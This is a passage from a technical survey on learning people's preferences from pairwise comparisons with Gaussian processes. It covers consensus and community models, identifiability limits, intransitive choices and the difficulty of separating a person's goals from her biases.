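Here μ_a is the general appeal of item a. The product of v_a and w_u multiplies each number in a short list for the item by the matching number in a list for the person, then adds the results. This works much like the weights and shared functions above. The last term, s_u, is a Gaussian process over item features that is specific to person u, so she can have tastes that nobody else shares.

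On the small sushi test, the combination scored 0.798 and Gaussian processes without the shared part scored 0.875, where lower is better. The combination did better even though Khan and colleagues left out μ_a in this test. With 5,000 people and 100 types of sushi, adding the personal Gaussian processes to the shared part improved the score from 0.730 to 0.690. The method also handled film ratings from about 45,600 people, using up to three million comparisons at a time. Each comparison paired a film that a person had given five stars with one they had given one star, so the data contain few close calls, which make preferences hard to learn.

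Khan and colleagues also simulated a new user who always preferred comedies to other films. As her answers came in, the model predicted with increasing confidence that she would choose comedies, while its predictions for dramas against action films stayed near 50%. Her answers gave no evidence about that choice, and the model didn't infer a preference for her from the tastes of other comedy fans.

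Simpson and Gurevych had a different reason for modelling a crowd. Researchers often pay many annotators to compare items and want a single ranking at the end. The usual methods estimate how accurate each annotator is and treat disagreement as error. An annotator with unusual but steady tastes then looks careless. Simpson and Gurevych instead give every person a shared consensus function t plus personal departures from it:

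f_u(a) = t(a) + w_u1 v₁(a) + … + w_uC v_C(a).

All the functions are Gaussian processes over item features. The consensus function t also provides a sensible starting point for predicting a new person's answers. The biases of the people who judged a particular item no longer have to distort the consensus.

They tested this on judgments of which of two arguments from online debates was more convincing. The training data had about 1,440 workers, who made about 11 comparisons each. Each test held out the arguments for one side of one debate, while the training data included the other side of the same debate. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions:

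| Model | Consensus | All workers | Workers with over 50 training comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement treated as error | 75 | 69 | 71 |
| One utility function for everyone | 77 | 71 | 72 |
| Consensus and personal departures | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Personal functions without a consensus | – | 68 | 74 |

Modelling the differences between workers improved even the prediction of their consensus. The gains in accuracy were small, but the improvement in the predicted rankings was statistically significant. Dropping the consensus from the model lowered accuracy by four percentage points across all workers, but did not lower it for those with over 50 comparisons, presumably because their own answers made up for its absence.

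Even the best model got about a quarter of the individual answers wrong, and accuracy figures alone can't show how many of those errors were avoidable. Repeating questions could help estimate the highest accuracy any model could reach. If workers contradicted themselves on 20% of repeated pairs, for example, even a model with their exact utility functions would predict at most 89% of their answers correctly.

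## How can a model find communities with different preferences?

A consensus is of little use when a population splits into groups with opposite tastes, such as clients who want a central flat and others who want space on the outskirts. Birlutiu and colleagues divided their listeners into groups by hand.

*Learning Community-Based Preferences via Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Abbasnejad, Sanner and colleagues, 2013) presents a model that finds communities automatically. Each community has its own utility function over the items, each person belongs to one community, and the number of communities is not fixed in advance. Abbasnejad gives the details in a chapter of his thesis.

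### A prior over groupings

The model needs a prior probability for every way of dividing people into communities, and a Dirichlet process provides one. Suppose the agent's clients arrive one at a time. The first client starts a community. When the N-th client arrives, she joins an existing community with n members with probability

n/(N − 1 + λ),

and starts a new one with probability λ/(N − 1 + λ). The number λ, called the concentration, controls how readily new communities form. Before any answers, two people share a community with probability 1/(λ + 1), as Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, point out. With λ = 1, this is one half.

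The number of communities to expect in advance is the sum of each person's chance of starting a new one. For λ = 1, it is about 4.7 for 60 people and 7.5 for 1,000, so the number keeps growing, but slowly.

Each community then has its own utility function, drawn from a Gaussian process over the items with its own kernel parameters. One community of car buyers can care about engine size and ignore the gearbox, while another does the reverse. Members of a community share the same utility function, so the model treats any disagreement between them as noise.

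### Fitting utilities and moving people

If the program knew who belonged together, it could pool each community's answers and fit a utility function as if one person had given them all. If it knew the utility functions, it could work out which one best explains each person's answers. It knows neither, so it alternates between the two tasks:

1. Assign everyone to communities arbitrarily.
2. For each community, fit the kernel by marginal likelihood and approximate the posterior over its utility function by expectation propagation.
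3. Take each person out of her community in turn. Score every existing community by its number of remaining members times the probability it gives to her answers. Score a new community by λ times the probability of her answers under the prior. Then draw her next community at random, in proportion to the scores.
4. Return to step 2 and repeat until the communities settle down.

This is a form of Gibbs sampling, which explores a complicated posterior by redrawing one part at a time. Step 3 can treat any client as the latest arrival because the Dirichlet process gives a grouping the same probability whatever order the clients arrived in. The draw is random because always picking the best-scoring community could leave the program stuck with a poor grouping.

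Suppose the agent has nine other clients, six in a community that likes central flats and three in one that likes space. The tenth client has answered one question, choosing the large apartment B over the central apartment A, and λ = 1:

| Community | Size or λ | Probability of her answer | Score | Chance that she joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central flats | 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 29% |
| Space | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 59% |
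| New | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12% |

The smaller community is the most likely one for her to join because it predicts her answer four times as well as the larger one, which is only twice its size. If she gives two more answers about unrelated pairs, and each community predicts them as well as it predicted the first, her chance of joining the smaller community rises to 90%.

The prior formula's denominator, N − 1 + λ, is 10 here. Abbasnejad defines N as the number of non-empty communities, which must be a slip, because N = 2 would make the prior probability of joining the central community 6/2, or 300%. *Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Generalized Mallows Models* (Meilă and Chen, 2012) correctly defines N as the number of data points, which are people in that paper. The slip doesn't affect the sampler, because every score has the same denominator and it cancels out.

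Calculating the probability that someone belongs to a new community takes more care when she has given many answers. Abbasnejad's formula multiplies the probabilities of her answers under one possible utility function, then averages the result over all the functions. His verbal description, a product of the probabilities of her preferences, could lead a programmer to average first and multiply afterwards. Suppose she compares all 45 pairs of ten sushi without a mistake, and the prior treats the ten as interchangeable. Her answers then amount to one of 3.6 million equally likely rankings, so their correct probability is one in 3.6 million. Averaging first gives each answer a probability of one half, and multiplying all 45 gives one in 35 trillion, so new communities would hardly ever form.

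A more serious problem is that step 3 counts a person's answers twice. The formula scores them with her current community's utility function, which was already fitted partly to those answers. Suppose a client has chosen A over B once, and the only other member of her community has compared unrelated apartments. The community's posterior gives her choice a probability of 73% (with the covariances used earlier), but without her own answer it would be 50%. The formula therefore favours keeping people in their current communities, most strongly in small communities and for people with many answers. Abbasnejad averaged over the utility functions because he expected this to make the sampler converge faster. He also mentions drawing one utility function per community at random instead, which would avoid the double counting.

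His prediction formula also needs a correction. As printed, it averages the communities' predictions using weights that depend on λ but not on the person's answers, so it would give everyone the same prediction. The weights should be the probabilities that this person belongs to each community.

### Smaller matrices

Abbasnejad tests the community model against what he calls the full GP, which is the model of Bonilla and colleagues with expectation propagation instead of Laplace's approximation. The full GP's matrix has a row for every combination of person and item, so 60 people and ten cars give 600 rows. The community model needs only one ten-row matrix per community. With seven communities, factorising these matrices takes about 7 × 10³ operations instead of 600³, roughly 31,000 times fewer.

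Step 3 takes time proportional to the number of people, because the program visits each person once per round. Adding people to a community doesn't enlarge its matrix. Abbasnejad and colleagues therefore describe their method as linear in the number of users, whereas earlier methods were cubic.

### Tests on sushi and cars

For the first test, Abbasnejad created 60 artificial users in four communities. He assigned each of ten items at random to one community, which liked it while the other three disliked it. The answers contained no noise. The other two tests used the sushi survey and a new set of preferences about cars. In each test, the program learned from 60% of every user's comparisons and predicted the other 40%.

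The *Car Preference Dataset* came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. In the part used here, 60 people in the United States compared all 45 pairs of ten cars, which differed in body type, gearbox, engine size and whether they were hybrids. For a second experiment with 20 cars, the researchers divided the 190 possible pairs into five sets of 38 so that no one had to compare them all. They repeated some pairs in reverse order to catch careless answers. They also recorded age, education, gender and region, although their age categories left out people between 35 and 40.

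| Data | Communities found | Accuracy, full GP | Accuracy, communities | Time, full GP | Time, communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 4 | 95.17% | 100% | 0.05 s | 0.04 s |
| Sushi | 8 | 62.13% | 62.04% | 2.10 s | 0.09 s |
| Cars | 7 | 64.00% | 64.17% | 0.89 s | 0.10 s |

In the synthetic test, the program put all 60 users in the right community, which shows that it can recover communities when they exist and differ sharply. On the real data, grouping people saved time but did not improve accuracy. The accuracy differences of about 0.1 percentage points are too small to be meaningful, given a spread of 5 to 9 points between repetitions.

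Abbasnejad describes the time saved on sushi as two orders of magnitude, but 2.10 seconds is only about 23 times as long as 0.09. The factor for cars is about nine. The timings are also hard to connect with the size of the matrices, because the full GP took 18 times as long on the car test as on the synthetic test, though both had 60 people and ten items. His stated aim was to reduce prediction time, so the figures probably leave out the repeated fitting in step 2.

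Matching the full GP may not be much of an achievement. On another sample from the sushi survey, Simpson and Gurevych's pooled model reached 65%, and their separate models reached 83% with 20 answers per person. Abbasnejad's users gave about 27 training answers each, and both of his models reached only 62%. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different samples and settings. But if eight communities predict no better than one, the program has either found the wrong communities or fitted their utilities badly. Abbasnejad could have checked this by testing a pooled model or separate models, but he didn't.

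He did describe the seven communities of car buyers by the features their members chose most often:

| Community | Body | Gearbox | Engine | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SUV | Automatic | 3.5 L | Non-hybrid |
| 2 | Sedan | Manual | 2.5 L | Non-hybrid |
| 3 | Sedan | Automatic | 2.5 L | Non-hybrid |
| 4 | SUV | Manual | 4.5 L | Non-hybrid |
| 5 | Sedan | Manual | 2.5 L | Hybrid |
| 6 | SUV | Automatic | 4.5 L | Non-hybrid |
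| 7 | SUV | Automatic | 2.5 L | Non-hybrid |

These look like recognisable kinds of buyer, and a dealer would find them easier to use than a matrix of similarities between people. But the communities average fewer than nine members, and several differ in only one feature. The most-chosen features also depend on which cars were on offer. If most of the ten cars weren't hybrids, "non-hybrid" would be chosen most often even in a community that didn't care about fuel.

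### Are the communities real?

The number of communities depends partly on λ, which Abbasnejad tuned by hand. For 60 people, the expected number of communities before anyone has answered a question is 4.7 if λ = 1 and 7.4 if λ = 2. The two tests with 60 people found four and seven communities. Enough answers can outweigh the prior, but we can't tell how far they did so here without the values of λ or results for several of them. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) warns that with limited data the choice of λ may matter more than the theoretical faults of the method.

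Miller and Harrison (2013) proved in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* that if λ is fixed and the data come from a finite number of groups, the posterior does not settle on the true number of groups, however many people take part. Their result covers discrete data, such as a list of choices between pairs. In practice, the samples often contain a few tiny extra groups.

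A small calculation shows where the extra groups come from. With λ = 1 and 60 people, the prior probability that everyone belongs to one community is 1/60. The probability that 59 belong together and one is alone is slightly higher, at 1/59, because any of the 60 could be the one alone. Moving one person out usually makes the fit worse, but by an amount that doesn't grow with the population, and a larger population has more people whose answers look unusual. Miller and Harrison's *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, also from 2013, shows that for data from a single normal distribution, the posterior probability of one group goes to zero as the data accumulate.

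They blame the way people use the model. A Dirichlet process mixture can still describe the distribution of the data very well, so a few tiny communities should do little harm to an agent who only needs to predict answers, but they matter to a researcher who reports how many kinds of client there are.

One remedy is to infer λ along with the other unknowns. Ascolani and colleagues proved that this can find the right number of groups in cases where a fixed λ fails. When there are several groups, their proof requires that the groups' data fall in ranges that don't overlap. Communities with different preferences don't meet this condition, because with noisy answers any community could produce any set of choices. Another remedy, a mixture of finite mixtures, puts a prior directly on the number of groups. *Modeling Preferences* (2023) applies it to the rankings and ratings in the sushi survey.

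Neither remedy helps if the people in a community aren't alike. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved that if the assumed shape of the groups is even slightly wrong, the inferred number of groups keeps growing with the data. Their proof covers shapes such as Gaussians, but not a fixed list of choices between pairs, which can only distinguish a limited number of groups. Still, the same reasoning applies to preferences. If clients' love of space varies smoothly from none to a lot, no communities exist, and the model can only approximate the variation by dividing it into groups. More data will justify finer divisions. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) calls inference about the "true" number of groups meaningless in some cases.

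Analyses of the sushi survey have reported different numbers of communities. Abbasnejad found eight. *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (2014) presents six, with most of the 5,000 people clearly assigned to one of them. *BayesMallows* (2019) reports somewhat different results for the same model because the earlier code had a bug. *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations* (2026) uses four, after weighing fit against simplicity. For each pair of sushi, it uses only the number of people who ranked one above the other. This discards the information about which answers came from the same person, which is the main evidence that lasting groups exist, so its groups depend heavily on the assumed form of the model.

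### Dirichlet processes for rankings

Meilă and Chen had already combined a Dirichlet process with rankings. Their model gives each group a central ranking, and a member's ranking becomes less probable the further it is from the central ranking. They applied the model to 53,757 applicants to Irish colleges, who each ranked up to ten of 533 courses. With λ set to 100 to encourage fine divisions, one typical run produced 177 groups, of which 114 had a single member.

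The large groups look much more convincing. Four runs each found between 23 and 27 groups with at least 1% of the applicants, and similar central rankings kept coming up. The five largest groups in the typical run had clear themes, such as business courses in Dublin, business courses elsewhere and engineering. Other researchers had earlier used a different kind of model and also separated applicants by subject and by whether the college was in Dublin. The prior can't explain these results, since with λ = 100 its expected number of groups is about 630.

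*Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli, 2026) is the most direct recent successor. It also gives each group a central ranking, but it accepts pairwise comparisons. In each round, the program fills in a complete ranking for each person, consistent with her answers, then reassigns people to groups much as in step 3. Unlike Gaussian processes, it can't handle a person's answers if they contain a cycle, because no ranking would agree with them, and it can't predict preferences for a new item, because it doesn't use descriptions of the items.

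Zuccato and colleagues simulated 100 people in three groups, each making about 30 comparisons among 30 items. Their method found the right number of groups in 26 of 30 data sets. The usual alternative is to fit models with two to six groups and look for a bend in a graph of how well they fit. This gave the right number in 10 data sets and no clear answer in 9. When the new method did find three groups, it assigned people to them as accurately as a model given the correct number in advance. These groups were easy to tell apart, though, because one group's central ranking was the exact reverse of another's.

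Zuccato and colleagues then turned to film ratings by 206 people. The posterior probability that there were two groups was about 98%. One group had 124 members with an average age of 32 and about 30% women, and the other had 82 members with an average age of 26 and about 12% women. The program hadn't used age or gender, so these differences suggest that the groups reflect something outside the model. For each person, the researchers had held back one comparison between two films. The model gave the correct answer an average probability of 68%, and so did an ordinary mixture with two groups. They don't report this figure for a single group, which would show whether dividing people into groups improves prediction.

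For every two people, Zuccato and colleagues calculate the share of rounds in which the pair belonged to the same group, which is more informative than a count of groups. People who nearly always end up together form a stable core, while someone who keeps moving doesn't clearly belong to any group. This method needs many rounds, and they used 200,000 for the films, discarding the first 25,000. Abbasnejad took his distribution of communities from round 15 for the synthetic and sushi data and round 36 for the cars. So few rounds can't show much about how certain the groupings are, especially if people tend to stay in the same group from one round to the next.

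### One community per person

Abbasnejad and colleagues write that their method learns "each user's fraction of community membership", but their model places each person in exactly one community at a time. If a client is placed with people who prefer central flats in half of the rounds and with people who prefer space in the other half, the split reflects uncertainty about where she belongs, not that she cares about both. As she answers more questions, the program should place her more often in one community, or create a new one for her, even if she does care about both.

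*Learning Mixed Membership Mallows Models from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) treats a person as a mixture of shared types, just as a document can cover several topics. Some of her comparisons follow one type and some follow another. Houlsby and colleagues go further by giving each person a continuous weight on each shared function. For future work, Abbasnejad suggests the Indian buffet process, a prior under which a person can have several features at once.

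A person may also have different preferences in different situations. *Context-Aware Preference Learning System Based on Dirichlet Process Gaussian Mixture Model* (2024) uses a Dirichlet process to group the environments in which one user makes comparisons, instead of grouping users. This might suit someone who wants one room temperature for exercising and another for relaxing.

If a model assigns each person to just one community and favours large communities, it can at first put people with unusual tastes in the wrong one. Suppose 990 clients like central flats, ten like space, and a newcomer's first answer is four times as probable in the small community as in the large one. Her probability of belonging to the small community is still only about 4%, and she has to give four such answers before it becomes the more likely of the two. This is reasonable if 99% of future clients will want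 central flats, but it means that people with unusual tastes must answer more questions before they get good recommendations. It is a mistake if the agent's earlier clients aren't typical of the new ones.

Hard membership also requires members to have equally strong preferences. Suppose two clients both prefer A to B, but one chooses A 98% of the time and the other 69%. If the noise is the same for everyone, the utilities of A and B must differ by about 2 for the first client and 0.5 for the second, so the clients can't share a utility function. With enough answers, the program will put them in different communities, although the agent should recommend the same apartment to both. *Black-Box Test-Time Personalization* (2026) avoids this by grouping users who rank the options in the same order, even if their utility functions differ.

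Many recent methods keep the stricter assumption that everyone in a cluster has the same preferences. *Online Clustering of Dueling Bandits* (2025) gives all users in a cluster one reward function and learns the clusters while still collecting comparisons. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) works with comparisons already collected and an unknown number of clusters. It acknowledges that members of a real cluster would have similar rather than identical preferences.

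If the communities exist, sharing answers within each one can reduce the number of questions each person has to answer. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) studies users who fall into a few types, where users of the same type choose according to a Bradley-Terry model with the same scores. It proves that an algorithm can estimate the scores accurately for most users from a few comparisons each, provided there are enough users of each type.

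*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) introduces PREC, a method that alternates between assigning users to clusters and improving a reward model for each cluster, using feedback from everyone in it. When each user had given little feedback, PREC found more coherent groups than methods that first fitted a model to each person and then grouped those models, because the individual models were unreliable. The paper presents this joint approach as new to the best of its authors' knowledge, but the 2013 sampler already alternated between the same two steps.

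## What can comparisons not reveal about what a person values?

Better priors and questions let a system learn more from each answer, but some things about the apartment hunter would stay unknown even if she compared every pair of apartments a million times. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the kind collected would determine it. Comparisons leave several important quantities unidentified.

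### Origin and scale

Every choice probability in the model depends on (f(a) − f(b))/s. Adding 5 to all the utilities doesn't change the differences, and multiplying both f and s by ten doesn't change the ratio, so no set of answers can distinguish between these versions. Adding the same constant to every prior covariance lets the general level of her utilities vary more, but the constant cancels in the preference kernel, so all predictions stay the same.

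Pairwise comparisons don't set a zero point for utility, so a model can rank fifty apartments perfectly without showing whether a renter would be happy in any of them. A letting agent can solve most of this problem by adding "stay where you are" to the options, which gives each apartment a utility relative to the renter's present home.

The scale is harder to fix. Setting s = 1 makes the unit of utility one standard deviation of comparison noise, but utility differences then measure strength of preference only if the noise is the same for every pair. Suppose a person compares two identical flats, one of them £5 a month cheaper, and picks the cheaper one 99% of the time. She then compares a flat in the city with a house by the sea and picks the house 70% of the time. The model estimates the first utility difference as 2.33 and the second as 0.52, as if £5 a month mattered to her four times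 as much as the choice between city and sea. The first pair was probably just easier to compare.

The answers can partly test the assumption of equal noise, because under it the utility differences should add up. If she chooses A over C 69% of the time and C over B 69% of the time, each difference is 0.5, so she should choose A over B 84% of the time. If she does so 98% of the time, the assumed noise is wrong. But a model that gives each pair its own noise level can fit any frequencies that agree with some ranking, and the sizes of the utility differences are then arbitrary.

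*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that how much comparisons reveal depends on the errors people make. In its setting, each step of a course of action has a reward, and people compare stretches of behaviour by their total reward. If people's errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with a known noise level, unlimited answers determine the reward of every possible step. They also determine the zero point of the reward scale, since one of the stretches can be empty. If people never make errors, the answers determine much less. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number never changes the answers, and in some environments the answers reveal only the order of the rewards and which ones are zero. So someone who makes mistakes can reveal more than someone who doesn't, but Skalse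 and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the precise form of the mistakes.

Other kinds of answer can help to fix the scale. *Efficient preference learning with pairwise continuous observations and Gaussian Processes* (2011) describes a model in which people indicate how strongly they prefer one option to the other. On simulated data, it learned faster than a model with yes-or-no answers, even under adverse noise. Using a real person's graded answers would require the further assumption that the same slider position means the same strength of preference for every pair. Gambles between apartments also provide a scale, but it reflects her attitude to risk. Response times need their own model of how people decide. None of these signals makes her scale comparable with another person's.

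An agent that only has to recommend the best apartment can ignore this problem, because the best apartment stays the best under any change of origin or scale. The problem becomes serious when a system has to weigh a small chance of a bad result against a likely improvement.

### Choices that fit no single utility function

A utility function requires transitive preferences, and people's choices sometimes form cycles. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce such cycles reliably. He used five gambles, each with a single prize:

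| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win, so Tversky expected some people to choose the one with the larger prize. The difference in chances between a and e was obvious, so he expected the same people to choose e, which was more likely to win.

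He tried this on 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed signs of the pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each compared every pair 20 times. Six had cycles in their majority choices, and the cycles were statistically significant for five. The first student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%. With a single utility function and equal noise, these figures imply that the student would choose a over e more than 99.9% of the time, but the student did so only 15% of the time. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students afterwards, they were almost certain that their choices had been transitive.

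Tversky's experiment shows that cycles can occur, but not how common they are, because he picked both the students and the gambles to produce them. In a single session with 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with these gambles, and 6 showed it when he made the differences in the chance of winning larger.

In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober doubt that even these were real cycles. They describe an adviser who always meets her student at whichever of two proposed places is closer. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, and the order of the three possible meeting places, from nearest to farthest, is ABC on the first day, BCA on the second and CAB on the third. Over many weeks she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time, although every choice follows a consistent ranking.

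If someone's choices come from a changing mixture of rankings like this, any three options x, y and z must satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

The choices of Tversky's first student exceed this limit for gambles a, d and e, with 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15. With 20 choices per pair, however, the excess is only about one standard error. Regenwetter and colleagues reexamined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and concluded that violations were rare, occurring about as often as chance alone would produce. Birnbaum (2010) also found few people whose choices fitted the kind of rule Tversky proposed, in which people ignore small differences in the most important feature.

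Even if all these critics are right, the standard Gaussian process model, which assumes one utility function with independent errors, can't produce the proportions in the adviser's choices. Its best fit gives the three places equal utility and predicts 50% for every pair. A system that also recorded which building she was teaching in could predict every choice, so an apparent cycle may mean that the data leave out something relevant.

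### Modelling the comparison itself

In *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2020) put the Gaussian process directly on g(a, b), the strength with which she favours a over b, instead of on a utility function. They use the kernel mentioned earlier that allows cycles, k(a, c)k(b, d) − k(a, d)k(b, c). With a suitable k, this model can approximate practically any continuous function for which g(b, a) = −g(a, b), including one in which she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

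This freedom makes each answer less informative. In the earlier example, her choice of A over B raised the chance of C over B to 70.5%, and the chance of D over B to 60.8%, although D was unrelated to the other apartments. With the new kernel, scaled so that her chance of repeating the first answer is still 73.2%, the chance of C over B is 67.9%. The chance of D over B stays at 50%, because without a utility function, B's loss to A is no longer evidence about how B compares with an unrelated apartment.

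Chau and colleagues compared their model with the utility-based one and with two ordinary classifiers that received both descriptions side by side. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over 20 random splits of the data:

| Data | Generalised GP | Utility-based GP | Ordinary GP classifier | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon contests | 78 | 51 | 72 | 71 |
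| Lizard contests | 83 | 80 | 78 | 77 |
| American football | 59 | 51 | 58 | 65 |
| Citations between papers | 74 | 66 | 70 | 62 |

The generalised model beat the utility-based one on every data set, and the difference was significant on all but the lizard data. Chau and colleagues conclude that inconsistent preferences are widespread, but none of these data sets records a person choosing between options. The citation result is particularly weak evidence of cycles, because papers nearly always cite older papers. A ranking by date would therefore fit almost all of the citations, so the improvement must have come from something other than cycles.

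### Conflicting utilities and small differences

Someone may also find it hard to choose because she cares about several things that conflict. Benavoli and colleagues give each concern its own utility function and Gaussian process, and let one option dominate another only if it is better on all of them. Suppose A is one unit better than B for location and one unit worse for space, with s = 1. The probability that A is judged better on both is 0.84 × 0.16, or 13%. B has the same probability, so there is a 73% chance that neither dominates.

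The model learns from lists instead of pairs. A person looking for an apartment marks every one she wouldn't rule out, and the model treats each rejected apartment as worse on all of her concerns than at least one she kept. Nobody has to specify the number of concerns in advance, because the program picks the number that best predicts choices left out of the fitting.

Forced choices between pairs hide this kind of conflict. If she has to pick A or B, she may pick each half the time, like someone who finds them equally good. A small improvement can distinguish the two cases. If the landlord cuts the rent of A by £10, an indifferent person should lean towards A, while a person torn between location and space will probably still be torn. The disadvantage of modelling the conflict is that the agent often ends up with a shortlist instead of a single recommendation, because the model has no rate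 at which she would trade space for location.

Some differences are too small to notice. Benavoli and Azzimonti include a model of limited discernment, based on an idea from the psychologist Duncan Luce, in which a person can reliably rank two options only if their utilities are far enough apart. A tenant may see no difference between rents of £1,000 and £1,020, or between £1,020 and £1,040, and still prefer £1,000 to £1,040. Her indifference isn't transitive, even though she has an ordinary utility function for money.

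### Separating rankings from cycles

Developers of language models collect comparisons between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, split the score for a pair into two parts:

score(a, b) = r(a) − r(b) + c(a, b).

The first part is an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward. The second is a cyclic part, which should average zero for each answer over all its possible rivals. Suppose A beats B by 2 on the log-odds scale, B beats C by 2, and A beats C by only 1. Each answer's reward is its average score against all three answers, counting zero against itself, which gives 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. These rewards predict that A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 2. Subtracting these margins from the original ones leaves a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats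 A, each by 1.

On constructed data with three answers that beat one another in a cycle and a fourth that beats them all, this hybrid learned faster and more accurately than a purely cyclic model. On RewardBench 2, where the task is usually to pick the best of four answers, it scored 57.6% with a small language model, compared with 56.4% for the best alternative, and 71.0% with a larger one, compared with 70.1%.

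These gains are weak evidence that real preferences contain cycles. The benchmark measures the quality of answers, not whether preferences contain cycles, and some versions of the larger model scored slightly higher with parts of the design removed. Huang and colleagues also found that the average behind the cyclic part of their model was not zero, so that part may be capturing some of the ordinary ranking. Any cycles in the data may also come from pooling people. Three people with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB together produce the same proportions as the adviser, although none of them has cyclic preferences.

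### Goals or mistakes?

All these models treat errors as random, but people also make systematic ones. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a combination of a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, which is compatible with any reward function because some planner would produce it whatever the reward. If she always chooses the central flat, she may want a central flat and choose well, or want a large one and choose as badly as possible.

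The Gaussian process model has the same ambiguity. Suppose we replace its likelihood with Φ(−(f(a) − f(b))/s), which describes someone who tends to pick the option she values less. The zero-mean prior gives f and −f the same probability, so the two models have the same marginal likelihood for any set of answers. If a system starts by assigning the two models equal probability, it will still do so after any number of comparisons.

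Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the second, perverse model. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner takes very little code, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one.

Some absurd explanations may be simpler still. One is that she wants nothing and behaves as she does anyway. Another is that she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does, and always maximises her reward. Each needs little more than a description of her behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because running the planner on the reward has to reproduce the behaviour. A reasonable explanation also has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how big those mistakes are.

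Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it. For instance, they note that judgments of what is rational vary between cultures and can change when a person hears an argument. Their measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conclude that learning someone's goals requires normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasoning well, and that these assumptions can't come from observing the person's behaviour.

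The probit likelihood assumes that the option a person chooses more often is the one she values more. This is plausible in general, but it ignores consistent biases. Suppose good photographs add b(a) to the apparent utility of apartment a, while f(a) is how much she actually values it. Her choices then depend on f + b, and no number of answers can separate the two. If f and b have priors with the same kernel, but f has three times the variance, the model will attribute three quarters of every estimated difference to her values and a quarter to the photographs, a split that comes entirely from the prior.

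### What extra assumptions can recover

Researchers can sometimes correct for a bias they know about. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Someone who knows that people underestimate how long tasks take won't infer that the student wanted to miss the deadline. But assuming the wrong bias can be as misleading as assuming none. Someone who assumes the student overvalues short-term rewards might infer that the student loves writing late at night.

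Shah and colleagues then tested whether a program could learn the biases from data. They simulated people moving through grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some of these people were short-sighted, some were too confident or not confident enough, and half of them also made random errors. The program assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar grids. It inferred each person's goals from their behaviour, and its score was the share of the possible reward that someone would obtain by pursuing the inferred goals:

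| What the program assumed | Average score |
|---|---|
| People plan perfectly | 67% |
| People plan well, apart from random errors | 80% |
| An unknown planning style that starts out close to perfect | 86% |
| An unknown planning style, with the goals known in most grids | 90% |
| An unknown planning style and nothing else | 3% |

The last row agrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, since the program recovered almost nothing without an assumption about rationality or goals. The rows above it show that the program can recover a great deal with fairly mild assumptions. An exact model of the person did better still when it was correct, scoring 98% for people who planned perfectly, compared with 87% for a learned style with known goals. But the same model scored only 9% for people whose only fault was random error. All the people were simulated, and real people may have different biases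 in different tasks.

A known bias can even help reveal what a person values. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of two rewards that can be reached only by passing a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist reveals hers by taking the risk and heading for the reward she wants more.

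Skalse and colleagues check whether the remaining ambiguity would change the decision. If the same action is best under every reward function that fits the data, a system doesn't need to know which one is true. They also prove that this can fail when circumstances change, because demonstrations in one environment may leave the reward function almost unconstrained in another where the same actions have different effects. Comparisons with a known form of error do better, because they determine the reward of each possible step separately. But these proofs assume that the model of human choice is correct, so they don't measure the damage from a wrong assumption about human error.

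### Are preferences values?

If we knew the apartment hunter's biases and could predict all her choices, we would know her preferences, meaning how she ranks the options. Her values are the things that matter to her and give her reasons for that ranking, such as looking after her mother or having room for friends to stay. Preferences can be poor evidence of values in several ways.

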